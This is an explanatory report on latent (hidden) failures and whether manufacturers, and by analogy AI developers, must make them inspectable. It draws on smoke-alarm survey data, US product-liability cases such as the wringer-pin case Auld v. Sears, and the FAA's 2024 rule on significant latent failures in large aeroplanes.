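# Duties to make hidden failures of AI systems visible to users and deployers

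## What is a latent failure, and what does it mean to make one inspectable?

Engineers call a failure latent when nobody detects it and nothing signals it at the time it occurs. A smoke alarm with a dead battery is an everyday example. It is as silent as a working alarm, so people discover the failure only when there is a fire or someone presses the test button. Many other products can fail this way. A pin can wear down inside a closed machine, and an AI tool can read medical scans a little less accurately each month while its reports look the same. Whether manufacturers must reveal such failures, and whether AI companies should, is partly an engineering question and partly a legal one.

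Many household alarms do not work. For *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024), commissioned by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, interviewers tested 1,314 alarms in 985 American homes. About 13% had a missing or exhausted battery and worked again once the interviewer fixed the problem. Another 9% did not work at all, and the newest of those dated from 2022. Of the households that believed all their alarms were working, 16% had at least one with a fault. Only 6.9% of the interviewers' contact attempts ended in a completed survey, so the national figures could be somewhat different, but there would probably still be a gap between what households believe about their alarms and whether they work.

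A low-battery chirp lets a householder know that an alarm is running out of power while it still works. The National Fire Alarm and Signaling Code from the US fire-safety association NFPA (2019) requires alarms with sealed batteries to start chirping before the battery is too weak to sound an alarm. When the chirping starts, the battery must still hold enough charge for four minutes of full alarm followed by seven days of chirping at least once a minute. The householder may silence the chirp for up to 12 hours at a time. The chirp doesn't make the battery last longer, but it is hard to miss for anyone at home. A family that leaves for a fortnight on the day the chirping starts may come back to a silent alarm and a failure that is latent again.

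### Latent failures, evident failures and latent defects

The wording that regulators use comes from aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs in the United States. Its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which covers large aeroplanes, describes latent failures as those "not detected or annunciated when they occur". Annunciating a failure means signalling it with a light, a sound or a message. An evident failure, by contrast, is one that the system's operators notice in normal use, such as a flat tyre or a screen that goes black.

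Failures stay hidden in two ways. Some equipment, like the smoke alarm or a fire extinguisher, sits on standby, and nobody finds out whether it works until they need it. Other equipment runs all the time and keeps producing normal-looking output after it has failed. A fuel gauge stuck at half full does this, as does the AI tool whose accuracy is slipping.

A latent failure often does no harm by itself. A dead fire alarm hurts nobody until there is a fire. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), uses the term "significant latent failure" only for one that would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with some further failure or event. Because a hidden failure may do no harm until then, it can go unnoticed for years, and every uneventful day looks like evidence that the equipment is fine.

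A latent defect is a flaw in a product that a user would not find by ordinary examination. Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law, in *Latent Defect* (1996), defines it as a defect "not discoverable by reasonable or customary inspection". *Part 46* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, calls a defect "patent" if it exists when the buyer accepts the goods and is not latent. A latent defect differs from a latent failure because it can exist from the first day, before anything has failed. It can also lead to an evident failure, as when a bicycle fork with an invisible crack snaps. A latent failure can occur without any defect, for example when a smoke alarm battery runs down after years of service.

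Aviation's terms fit software less well. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended". It counts a mistake in design or implementation as an "error", which may cause failures but is not one. Code does not wear out, so for AI the word "failure" must be broadened to cover a system that never did what its operators rely on it to do, as well as one that did and then stopped.

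### What "inspectable" means

A failure is inspectable if the person responsible can find it in time to act, with a method practical enough that people will use it. US aviation rules contain the same idea. For large aeroplanes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires the means of inspecting each item to be "practicable for the inspection interval", so an access hatch that takes two days to open would not be suitable for a daily check. The helicopter rule, *Inspection provisions* (eCFR), requires a means of closely examining every part that needs recurring inspection.

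The detection interval is the time between the start of a latent failure and its discovery. Regular checks limit how long it can be. If a householder tests an alarm once a year and the battery is equally likely to die on any day, a dead battery goes unnoticed for six months on average and a year at most. Monthly tests cut the average to about two weeks. The FAA uses a related term, "exposure time", for the period between one moment when an item is known to be working and the next. The detection interval can be no longer than the exposure time.

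The arithmetic assumes that somebody does the test and that the test finds the fault. CPSC found that 7% of households with smoke alarms tested them at least monthly, as it recommends, and 33% never did. Among those that never did, 8% could not physically reach the alarm, so the test button was not a practical means of inspection for them even though it was visible. Pressing the button is also not a thorough test, which requires a spray of test smoke.

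### Ways to deal with a hidden failure

Suppose a machine holds up a heavy load with a steel pin inside a closed housing, where nobody can see the pin wear. The manufacturer has seven broad options, which differ most in how much work they leave for other people.

| Measure | Applied to the pin | What someone must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the failure by design | Use a joint with no pin to wear out | Nothing |
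| Expose the part | Fit a removable cover over the pin | Take off the cover and look |
| Move it into view | Put the pin on the outside, where the operator walks past | Recognise wear when it appears |
| Add an indicator | Fit a sensor that lights a lamp when the pin shifts | Notice the lamp, stop work, keep the sensor in order |
| Set an inspection interval | Specify a check after a set number of hours of use | Schedule the check and carry it out |
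| Give a warning | Tell owners that the pin can break without any sign | Read the warning, believe it and act |
| Make the system stop safely | Add a brake that catches the load if the pin breaks | Repair the pin before restarting |

An indicator, here and for AI, is any signal that reports a system's condition to its operator, such as a lamp, a message or a confidence score.

The FAA lists eleven techniques of fail-safe design and advises that one technique alone is seldom adequate. The techniques include backup systems, failure indication, "checkability" and a designed failure path that directs the effects of a failure somewhere less dangerous. *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, a work on scheduled maintenance for complex equipment, allows for four kinds of task. Mechanics can look for signs of an approaching failure, rework a part before it reaches an age limit, discard it before that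 limit, or look for failures that have already happened without the crew noticing, a task that exists only because some failures are latent.

Wiring smoke alarms to the mains comes close to removing the failure by design. According to NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, hardwired alarms operated in 94% of the fires large enough to trigger them, and battery-powered alarms in 81%. Some of that difference may come from the homes, since the ones with wired alarms are probably newer. But mains power can fail too, so the NFPA code requires a second power source that can run the alarm for a week. That backup can die unnoticed while the mains supply keeps the alarm going. Redundancy often makes a system safer while removing the symptom that would have let somebody notice the first failure, which is a good reason to pair a backup with an indicator.

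### Somebody has to act

Any measure that relies on people is only as effective as their response. CPSC asked the 85 households that did not think all their smoke alarms were working to explain why. Of these, 31% had not got around to fixing the problem and 27% had disabled an alarm on purpose. Nine households had taken out the batteries, and four of the nine said the alarm would not stop beeping or chirping. These numbers are tiny, but they show how a householder can understand a working indicator and still respond by removing the battery.

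Data from actual fires support this. Safety+Health's *Nearly 60 percent of home fire deaths involve missing, malfunctioning smoke alarms*, which covers US home fires from 2012 to 2016, reports that missing or disconnected batteries were the problem in 43% of the cases with malfunctioning alarms. The next tenant may well not know that a previous one removed the battery.

False alarms make this worse. In the CPSC survey, 42% of households with smoke alarms had heard one go off in the past year with no fire, mostly because of cooking. A quarter of those who never tested their alarms thought the occasional activation made testing unnecessary. The FAA lists failure indication and the crew's procedure for responding to it as separate techniques. Installing a warning light does not ensure that a trained person knows what to do when it comes on, or has the time and authority to do it.

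### Developers, deployers and users

A smoke alarm in a rented flat has a manufacturer, a landlord who installed it and a tenant who relies on it. AI systems involve three similar parties. The developer, like the manufacturer, is the company that builds the model or system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, such as a hospital or a bank. The user is the person who operates it or acts on its output, such as a radiologist reading a scan that the software has marked. One person can be both deployer and user, as when a self-employed accountant uses a chatbot.

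The developer, the hospital and the radiologist each see different information. The developer normally knows how it trained the system and how the system did in testing, and it may be able to examine the system's inner workings, but it often does not know what happened to the patient. The hospital has the patient records and could, with some effort, compare a year of the tool's output with later diagnoses. It usually has no access to the training data or to test results the developer chose not to publish. The radiologist sees one output at a time, along with whatever indicator the developer has supplied.

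If that indicator is a confidence score, its usefulness depends on calibration, which is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated tool marks findings as 90% certain, about nine in ten of them are correct. The radiologist cannot check this from a single scan, so poor calibration is itself a latent failure.

A failure can be evident to one party and latent to another, and the information needed to notice it may be split among parties so that none of them does. Any duty to reveal failures therefore has to specify who must tell whom.

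### The law in outline

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people who could foreseeably be injured by one's conduct. Someone who breaches that duty and causes harm is liable in negligence. The injured person, the claimant, must prove the duty, the breach, the harm, and that the breach caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In a product case, for example, the claimant must show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

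American law recognises three kinds of product defect, all covered by the statute quoted in New Jersey Courts' *Design Defect* (1999), a set of model jury instructions. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specifications, such as one pin cast from bad steel. A design defect is a danger built into every unit, such as a pin placed where nobody can see it. A warning defect is a danger that remains because the instructions or warnings are inadequate, as when the manual never mentions the pin. Complaints about hidden failures mostly concern design and warnings.

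Sometimes a product so plainly falls short of what users expect, like a bicycle whose brakes do not hold, that a jury can find its design defective without further analysis. More often, the jury applies a risk-utility test, which weighs the harm a safer design would prevent against its cost and lost usefulness. In most US states, the claimant must also point to a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible and safer one that the manufacturer could have used. The New Jersey Courts add that the alternative must be safer overall, not just able to prevent this particular accident. A proposed sensor could fail that requirement if it gave so many false alarms that operators unplugged it.

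Strict liability for design ends up close to negligence because it involves so much weighing of what was reasonable. The New Jersey Courts frame the risk-utility question in terms of what a reasonably careful manufacturer would have sold. Manufacturers also have a defence if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left their control. Another defence covers inherent dangers that an ordinary user would recognise, but it is of little help with a latent failure, which by definition the user does not recognise.

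All these duties are owed to people who get hurt, and courts mostly enforce them afterwards, through damages. A regulator can enforce a duty owed to it before anyone is hurt. For example, a company that wants the FAA to certify a large aeroplane must assess the aircraft's latent failures before it carries passengers, and the agency can refuse the certificate. A regulator can also demand a specific analysis or inspection, while a jury can only decide, case by case, whether what the manufacturer did was good enough.

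Do manufacturers of physical products already have a duty to expose, relocate or warn about a part whose failure the user cannot see? And should AI developers have a comparable duty to the people who operate and oversee their systems? The answer to the second question could be no even if the answer to the first is yes, because the maker of the machine knows where the pin is and what a worn one looks like, while an AI developer may not know where the fault in its model is or how to recognize it.

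## Must a manufacturer expose, relocate or warn about a part whose failure the user cannot see?

In August 1938, the wringer on a woman's electric washing machine swung round and struck her as she pulled a sheet through its rollers to squeeze out the water. A pin inside the housing should have locked the wringer in place, but the pin had worn down until it slipped out of its ratchet. Her husband sued Sears, which had sold the machine as its own, and won at trial but lost on appeal in *Auld v. Sears* (1941). The judges of the New York Appellate Division disagreed about what a seller owes to people who cannot see a part wearing out.

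The family had used the machine every week since buying it in January of either 1936 or 1937. A small lever stuck out of the housing and moved the pin, but the pin was out of sight. The husband claimed the pin had lost an eighth of an inch. Pins of this kind usually lasted two to two and a half years and the wringer lasted ten, so a wringer would need three or four replacement pins over its full life.

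Four of the five judges dismissed the claim. They saw no evidence of a dangerous defect in the design or manufacture, only a part that had worn out after long use, and they held that a manufacturer has no duty to supply a machine that will not wear out. They considered periodic inspection and replacement of worn parts the remedy, but did not discuss how a household would learn that there was a pin to inspect. They accepted that manufacturers had lost earlier cases in which an ordinary buyer could not recognize a product's dangerous properties. The pin's danger was also hidden from an ordinary buyer, but the majority treated its failure as simple wear.

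Presiding Judge Lazansky agreed that the verdict could not stand, because the jury might have reached it on a warranty theory that the trial judge's instructions ruled out, but he wanted a new trial. Sears knew how long the pin and the wringer each lasted. He wrote that a jury could find that a reasonably careful householder would neither know nor worry about the pin, and that it should decide whether Sears ought to have told buyers that an interior part might need replacing within two years. He did not suggest a harder pin or one outside the housing, and on his view Sears could have kept selling the same machine with a warning tag attached. The New York Court of Appeals, in *Auld v. Sears, Roebuck and Company* (1942), affirmed the dismissal without giving reasons.

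In *Manufacturer's Negligence of Design or Directions for Use of a Product* (1962), the law professor Noel called the decision questionable and Lazansky's view sound, because the pin was concealed and wore out well before the rest of the machine. Noel added that the design itself was unreasonably dangerous without a warning on the machine. This describes the fault as one of design, though a warning tag would still have been enough to correct it.

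Noel also explained why courts accept warning claims more readily than design claims. A warning costs the manufacturer little, while a ruling against a design may force it to remodel or withdraw a popular product and encourages other buyers to sue. Judges also hesitated to let jurors second-guess experts. But in a Washington State case Noel described, the court held that the design of a Volkswagen's door lock could be found unreasonably dangerous. The door had flown open on a curve, and a small girl had fallen out. An engineer tested that car and sixteen others of the same model, and on about a quarter of them he could force open a door that looked properly shut. Noel thought this evidence weak, because the sample was small and the cars were at least two years old.

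Much of this case law concerns whether a judge or a jury should decide. The judge rules on whether the manufacturer owed a duty and whether reasonable people could find from the evidence that it broke that duty. If they could, the jury decides whether it did. So even if a claimant persuades an appeal court that a case should go to a jury, the manufacturer may still win.

### Defects that exist on the day of sale

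The law on hidden defects began with products that were already defective when they left the factory. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Cardozo considered a car that collapsed because one wheel had spokes of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and had not tested it, though a reasonable inspection could have found the defect. Cardozo rejected Buick's argument that it owed a duty only to the dealer who had bought the car. He held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully if the product is likely to endanger people when badly made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it "without new tests".

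That duty required Buick to inspect the wheel before selling the car, but not to supply a wheel that drivers could inspect. Cardozo also discussed an older case about a steam boiler that exploded, in which the buyer had tested the boiler and the manufacturer knew that its own test would not be the last. He accepted that this could affect how much care the manufacturer owed to other people. The wringer majority similarly relied on the idea that somebody else would do the checking, but nobody had arranged for a mechanic to check the family's wringer.

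In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords established a comparable duty in Britain. A woman drank some ginger beer from a sealed, opaque bottle before a decomposed snail floated out with the rest. Lord Atkin held that a manufacturer owes consumers reasonable care when it sells a product that will reach them as it left the factory, with "no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". Lord Thankerton reasoned that the manufacturer had brought himself into a direct relationship with the drinker by deliberately preventing anyone from examining the drink on the way. Lord Tomlin dissented because he thought a sealed container had no bearing on whether a duty existed and could only make carelessness easier to prove.

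The woman had also claimed that the manufacturer should have used clear bottles. This comes close to demanding a design that can be inspected, although she meant inspection by the manufacturer. The Lords decided that the facts she alleged would amount to a valid claim if she could prove them, but they did not decide whether the bottles had to be clear.

In both cases the customer's inability to check the product strengthened the claim against the manufacturer. But the wheel and the ginger beer were defective when sold, so a manufacturer can meet the duty in such cases by checking its products at the factory. That would not have helped with the wringer pin, which was sound when sold and worn out two years later.

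### Dangers in plain view

For a time, New York law protected manufacturers whose products were obviously dangerous. In 1945, Antonio Campo was tipping a crate of onions into an onion-topping machine when its rollers caught both his hands, which surgeons had to amputate. He sued, alleging that the machine had neither a guard nor a quick way to stop it. In March 1950, Judge McCurn wrote for the intermediate appeal court in *Campo v. Scofield* that Campo had described no hidden danger. The court dismissed his complaint but allowed him to amend it.

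The state's highest court then turned this into a general rule. A manufacturer of a plainly dangerous machine owed its users only a machine free from "latent defects and concealed dangers". The judges drew a comparison with the wringer case, saying that just as a manufacturer need not supply a machine that will not wear out, it need not guard people against an obvious danger. The comparison is odd because Campo could see the rollers, whereas the householder could not see the pin. If anything, a duty to protect users from concealed dangers ought to have helped the family in the wringer case.

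The rule lasted until 1976, when Judge Cooke wrote in *Micallef v. Miehle Co* that it was time to depart from it. Paul Micallef operated a 150-foot printing press. When a speck spoiled the printed pages, operators held a strip of plastic against the spinning plate to remove it, because stopping the press meant losing at least three hours. The rollers pulled in Micallef's hand. He knew the danger, and his foreman had told him to be careful. An engineer testified that three kinds of guard were available, two of them for more than thirty years, and that none would have interfered with the work.

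The court ordered a new trial and replaced the old rule with a duty of reasonable care, which it applied through a version of the risk-utility test. The obviousness of a danger still matters, but mainly in deciding whether the user was careful enough. In a law review article some years later, Phillips described a clear trend among courts towards treating obviousness as one factor among several.

Under the old rule, a manufacturer that left a dangerous part in plain view had a nearly complete defence. Now plain view may help, but a jury can still find that the part needed a guard. Cooke also quoted an earlier opinion in which the same court observed that many products reach buyers as sealed units, whose defects even an expert might find only by taking them apart. That is a reason to expect more of manufacturers, but the court did not conclude that they must stop sealing their products.

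### Parts that deteriorate

A manufacturer has a better argument for leaving a part's upkeep to the owner if the part is visible. That argument failed in the New York Appellate Division's *Flores v. E. W. Bliss Co* (1963). After a metal-stamping press injured a worker, someone found that a nut on the latch controlling the press's single strokes had partly unscrewed and that the cotter pin, a split metal pin that stops a nut from turning, was missing. The jury awarded the worker $117,366.35.

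The majority refused to dismiss the claim, partly because their earlier ruling in the case had settled the point. But they thought the award was far too high and ordered a new trial unless the worker accepted $50,000. They also wrote that everyday experience with cotter pins did not decide the case, because using one in this latch required specialised knowledge.

Two judges would have dismissed the claim. McNally, dissenting in *Flores v. E. W. Bliss Co*, argued that the screw, cotter pin and washer "were not concealed" and that inspecting them was the employer's job. He relied on the wringer case, although the pin in that case was hidden. The principle that an employer must look after the parts it can see is sensible enough, but the New York Court of Appeals, in *Flores v. E. W. Bliss Co* (1964), affirmed the majority's decision against the manufacturer without an opinion.

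In *Mickle v. Blackmon*, Justice Brailsford of South Carolina had to distinguish ordinary wear from a weakness present from the start. In 1962 a collision threw Janet Mickle, a 17-year-old passenger in a 1949 Ford, onto the gearshift lever. The plastic knob on the end shattered, and the steel rod entered her body and left her permanently paralysed below the chest. Ford had made the knob from a white plastic that deteriorates in sunlight. The knob had developed hairline cracks, and although it still worked as a handle, it no longer protected anyone from the rod. Ford switched to black plastic for its 1950 model, and the black knobs never developed these cracks.

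The jury awarded Mickle $312,000 against Ford, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and entered judgment for the company. The state's Supreme Court reversed that judgment in 1969, holding that the evidence was strong enough for a jury. It ordered a new trial against Ford rather than restore the award, because the trial judge had given misleading instructions about safe design and an unsuitable one about warnings.

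Brailsford accepted the rule from the wringer case that manufacturers need not make machines that never wear out. But the knob was fixed to the lever and did not wear as moving parts do, and Ford knew about the plastic's weakness when it chose the material. The thirteen years between the car's sale and the accident were a serious obstacle to the claim but did not defeat it. Brailsford thought the important question was why the knob had failed, and a jury could find that it would have shattered in a similar crash much earlier.

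Anyone who looked at the knob could see the cracks, but Brailsford still considered the danger concealed because an ordinary person would not necessarily understand how the cracks affected the knob's strength. A failure can therefore stay latent even when the part is in full view. This weakens the case for viewing windows and exposed parts in products for the general public, unless the user also learns what a failing part looks like.

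Ford also could not simply blame the owner for not replacing the knob, since a jury could find the owner's inaction foreseeable. The wringer majority thought it enough to say that worn parts should be replaced, whereas Brailsford's approach requires the manufacturer to consider whether owners will actually replace them.

Ordinary wear is not a complete defence for a manufacturer when a safety part wears out much too soon. In the New York case *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, a plastic shield covered the rotating driveline of a tractor-powered post-hole digger. The owner removed the shield after years of use had damaged it beyond repair, and the driveline later caught Jessica Bowers and severely injured her. Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) wrote the opinion affirming the decision in her favour. Manufacturers can often defend themselves by showing that somebody substantially modified the product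 after the sale. The New York Appellate Digest's *A Third-Party’s Removal of a Safety Device Did Not Require Summary Judgment* (2014) explains that this defence did not entitle the manufacturer to have the claim dismissed without a trial, because there was evidence that the shield had worn out prematurely.

### Designs that make inspection difficult or dangerous

Two Oregon Supreme Court decisions, seven years apart, come closer to addressing whether a manufacturer must make its product easy to check. In the earlier one, a worker had to grease a log-handling machine every day. His employer told him to climb onto its boom, where some of the grease fittings were about ten feet off the ground. There was no ladder or rail, and he slipped on the way down. He argued that the manufacturer should have put the fittings within reach of the ground or provided a safe way up.

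Justice Holman (1972), writing for the majority in *Askew v. Howard-Cooper Corporation*, rejected the claim. With the boom lowered, a worker standing on the ground could easily grease all but two of the fittings. Those two were 7 feet 8 inches up and awkwardly angled, but a worker could have greased them from a log or short ladder three feet high. Holman reasoned that the manufacturer did not have to expect an employer to choose an obviously dangerous method when safe ones were available. The case never reached a jury. Justice McAllister, dissenting, would have sent it to one because two safety engineers had testified that workers could be expected to climb on machinery to grease it.

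The later case was about a wood-fibre dryer. Operators checked the flame and the flow of fibre through an observation port, usually once in each eight-hour shift and after every restart. The manufacturer had covered the port with a removable glass lens. Fibre dust settled on the inside of the glass during normal operation, so an operator had to unscrew the cover, wipe the lens and put it back before looking through it. This took about a minute, compared with a few seconds to look through an open port, and the operator had to do it beside a machine that everyone knew could catch fire.

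The operators began leaving the port's cover off, and eventually nobody knew where it was. In November 1972, after two fires in one shift, a foreman sent a worker named Allen to look inside the restarted dryer. Allen had never checked this dryer and did not know the port had ever had a cover. As he put his face to the opening, an explosion sent flames through it and burned his face, neck and hands.

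The trial judge ruled for the manufacturer without letting the jury decide. Justice Lent (1979) reversed that ruling in *Allen v. Heil Co*, holding only that there was enough evidence for a jury to consider. A jury could infer that the glass was unusable for all practical purposes, and that the design therefore allowed inspection only through an open port. It could also find that a reasonably prudent manufacturer who knew this would not have sold the dryer. The court did not find the dryer defective, and it left open the manufacturer's defences that Allen had misused the machine and accepted the risk.

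The Oregon cases seem to differ in how much the safe method required of the worker. Standing on a box to grease two fittings is easy, but people will predictably skip cleaning a lens if it means spending a minute next to a dangerous dryer and the lens will soon be dirty again. A manufacturer who provides a means of inspection may have to consider whether anyone will use it.

But both men were hurt during maintenance or inspection, and neither claimed that a fault had gone unnoticed because the machine was hard to check. The decisions are good evidence that manufacturers must consider the safety of people who inspect their machines, but weaker evidence that they must make every failure inspectable.

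### When is a warning enough?

The leading modern statement of product law is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and legal scholars. A Restatement summarises case law and is not a statute. It binds a court only as far as the court finds it appropriate, as Lent remarked about the Third Restatement's predecessor.

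Under Section 2 of the Restatement, a product is defective in design only if leaving out a reasonable alternative design made it not reasonably safe. The test for warnings is the same, with reasonable instructions or warnings in place of the alternative design.

Someone injured when a hidden pin fails could propose a harder pin or a visible one as an alternative design. The Restatement's comments list maintenance and repair among the factors to consider when comparing designs, along with others such as production cost. Ease of inspection can therefore count in favour of an alternative, but it has no special priority.

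Exposing a part can also create a new danger. Noel recounted a Florida case in which the moving parts of a lounge chair cut off a man's finger while he was trying it out in a shop. The court said that if the chair needed the mechanism, the manufacturer should have put it in a housing. A cover over a moving part hides wear but also protects fingers, so removing it may make the product more dangerous. A window in the cover might avoid this problem if somebody keeps it clean.

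Under a comment in the second Restatement, a seller could assume that people would read and follow an adequate warning, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective. The third Restatement abandoned that position. Under it, a manufacturer should adopt a safer design if it reasonably can, rather than rely on a warning that would leave a significant risk. A warning can replace a redesign when the safer design would be unreasonable, for example because it costs too much or makes the product much less useful, or when little risk remains once people have the warning.

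A warning works best if it reaches someone who can act on it. Noel described an air crash in which carbon dioxide, used to fight fires, apparently leaked into the cockpit and made the pilots lose consciousness. The manufacturer knew of the danger from its test pilots, and it lost the case largely because it had not told the airline that crews needed to wear oxygen masks when releasing the gas. Trained crews with masks on board could have acted on that warning.

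A safer design would have protected both Janet Mickle and Micallef better than a warning. Brailsford thought it practically impossible for Ford to warn Mickle, a casual passenger in a thirteen-year-old car, about the gearshift knob. Micallef already knew that the press could catch his hand, so a warning would have added little.

The wringer pin is better suited to a warning, because the household could replace the pin if it knew when. A useful warning would need to identify the pin, state how long it lasts and explain how to get a new one. It would preferably be on the machine itself, where the owner would still see it two years after throwing away the packaging.

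### A worked example

To illustrate the risk-utility test, suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 machines with a hidden pin, and worn pins will cause five injuries over the machines' lives. Each injury costs $50,000, so the total loss is $250,000.

The manufacturer could fit each machine with a viewing window for $1, or $100,000 in all. This would prevent half the loss, because some owners would look through it and replace a worn pin. Or it could attach a tag to each machine telling owners to replace the pin every two years. The tags would cost five cents each, or $5,000 in all, and would prevent a fifth of the loss.

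Suppose also that the window would prevent every injury that the tag prevents. This would be true if the owners who follow tags also look through windows.

| What the manufacturer does | Cost of the measure | Remaining injury losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Tag only | $5,000 | $200,000 | $205,000 |
| Window only | $100,000 | $125,000 | $225,000 |
| Tag and window | $105,000 | $125,000 | $230,000 |

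Compared with doing nothing, the window passes the test because it costs $100,000 and saves $125,000. If the machine already has the tag, adding the window still costs $100,000 but saves only another $75,000, so it fails. A manufacturer that attached the tag therefore has a good defense against the claim that it should have fitted a window. A manufacturer that did neither could argue that a tag would have been better value, but it would then come close to admitting that it should have attached one.

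The result depends heavily on how much the two measures overlap and how serious the injuries are. If the window halved the losses that remained after the tag, it would save $100,000 and exactly pay for itself. If the two measures prevented entirely different injuries, the window would save its full $125,000, which is more than it costs. With the original overlap, the window is worth adding to the tag once each injury costs more than about $66,667.

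The claimant could also propose a harder pin as the alternative. Suppose it costs an extra 80 cents per machine, or $80,000 in all, and prevents nine-tenths of the loss. It would save $225,000 compared with doing nothing, or $175,000 if the tag were already there. Both savings exceed the cost, so the pin would pass either way. The claimant's best argument would then be that the pin should have lasted longer, and nobody would need to decide whether owners should have been able to see it.

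Real trials rarely have such exact figures. In the printing press case, Cooke noted that there was no evidence of what the guards would have cost relative to the whole machine. A jury may also be reluctant to weigh a crushed hand against the price of a window. The calculation is still useful because both sides must specify what the proposed design would cost, what it would prevent, and what the manufacturer had already done.

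### Would anyone have looked?

Even if a manufacturer should have fitted an inspection window, the claimant must prove that its absence caused the injury. Noel found that causation had seldom been a serious difficulty in cases about design or directions. Causation is likely to be harder to prove in cases about inspection because a window, unlike a guard, prevents injury only if someone looks through it, recognises the wear and replaces the part in time.

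A claimant normally has to prove that the missing measure would more likely than not have prevented the injury. In the worked example, the window would prevent half the injuries and the tag one in five, so without further evidence a claimant could not prove this for either measure, even though the tag is easily worth its cost across 100,000 machines.

Courts in many US states ease this difficulty in warning cases by presuming that the user would have followed an adequate warning. The manufacturer can try to show otherwise, perhaps with evidence that the claimant ignored similar notices. A claimant who complains about a missing window would probably have to rely on evidence of their own maintenance, such as service records or a habit of replacing other parts on schedule. A commercial laundry with a maintenance contract could produce this evidence more easily than a family with one washing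 machine. A third of the households with smoke alarms in the CPSC survey never tested them, so a jury might reasonably doubt that many families would check a pin.

That doubt also weakens the manufacturer's case. A manufacturer that argues nobody would have used a window can hardly claim that households could realistically have dealt with the pin by inspecting it periodically. The claimant can respond by proposing a design that works without anybody's attention. In an example Noel gave, a vaporizer boiled dry after about 45 minutes, overheated and started a fire that severely burned a baby. One complaint was that the vaporizer had no automatic shutoff, which would have protected the baby even if nobody was watching the water level.

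Causation was less of a problem in the dryer case because the employer already required operators to look inside. The dispute was about whether the design made that too dangerous. Claims about inspectability are probably strongest in workplaces like this, where the claimant can point to an inspection routine that the design obstructed.

### Is there a separate duty to make failures inspectable?

These courts asked whether the manufacturer had taken reasonable care over the design or given adequate warnings, and treated the difficulty of seeing or checking a part as evidence on those questions. None of them recognised a separate duty to make parts inspectable. Such a duty would let a claimant win by showing that a dangerous failure was hidden, that the manufacturer could have made it visible, and that doing so would have prevented the injury, without having to show that the product was unreasonably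 dangerous without the change. Regulators sometimes require inspection access directly, as the FAA does for aircraft.

American manufacturers have no general duty to expose or relocate a part just because users cannot see it fail. They may have to change the design if a feasible alternative would make the product safer at a reasonable cost, but the best alternative may still leave the part hidden. The case for a duty to warn is stronger when the manufacturer knows that a concealed part will wear out early and injure someone, and the user has no good reason to suspect it.

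If the wringer case arose today, Lazansky's theory would probably get it to a jury. Sears knew that the pin would wear out long before the wringer, and a warning tag would have cost very little. The family would still have to address whether a warning would have led them to replace the pin. They would find it harder to win by arguing that Sears should have moved the pin outside the housing, because they would need to show that an exposed pin was practical and safer overall, and that someone doing the weekly wash would have recognised an eighth of an inch of wear.

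## How do aviation and other regulated industries control hidden failures?

The manufacturer of a large aeroplane has to work out how often to check for hidden failures, a question no court answered about the pin in the wringer case. Before the FAA will approve the design, the manufacturer must identify failures that nobody would notice, remove them where it can, and show that checks will find the rest soon enough.

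### Why the FAA tightened its rule

In 1991 a Boeing 767 operated by Lauda Air took off with undetected contamination in a control valve of one of its thrust reversers, the devices that redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. A short circuit combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and the crash killed 223 people. The FAA cited this accident as an example when it proposed its new rule in 2022, because its existing regulations did not stop an aeroplane from flying when one more failure could cause a disaster.

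The agency also searched airlines' reports for latent failures that had done no harm only because no second failure followed. In one case, the control switch for a fire extinguisher had failed, which could have left the crew unable to control an engine fire. Two others involved a brake and a sensor in the system that increases the wings' lift. In both, another failure in that system could have made the aeroplane uncontrollable.

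Manufacturers already specified inspections for significant latent failures, which would be hazardous or catastrophic in combination with something else. But a government-industry task force reported in 2011 that no regulation required these inspections. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, had also recommended changes. According to Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024), the new rule addresses four of its recommendations from three accident investigations. In one of them, the NTSB asked the FAA to ensure that worn parts do not cause catastrophes.

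The rule took effect in September 2024. By 2022, the FAA had already been applying most of the rule's criteria for 15 years through decisions on individual aircraft designs, and Europe's aviation regulator had adopted similar criteria in 2020. This earlier use will make it hard to tell how many accidents the 2024 rule itself prevents, but it shows that manufacturers can meet the criteria.

### What the rule requires

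Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations requires that the more severe a dangerous condition is, the less likely it must be. It uses terms such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's guidance gives rough probabilities for them.

| Severity | What would happen | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
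| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

Aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. A latent failure can defeat this protection. If two valves have to fail before a thrust reverser deploys, and one has already failed unnoticed, the next flight depends on the other valve alone.

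Paragraph (b)(4) therefore requires the manufacturer to eliminate each significant latent failure as far as practical. Where that is impractical, the manufacturer must minimise the time the failure can stay hidden. The FAA wants manufacturers to start with monitors that alert the crew when a failure happens. If no practical and reliable monitor exists, the next best option is a frequent check, such as a test that runs whenever the system powers up. The agency calls periodic checks by mechanics or crew "undesirable" as a substitute for a practical and reliable monitor.

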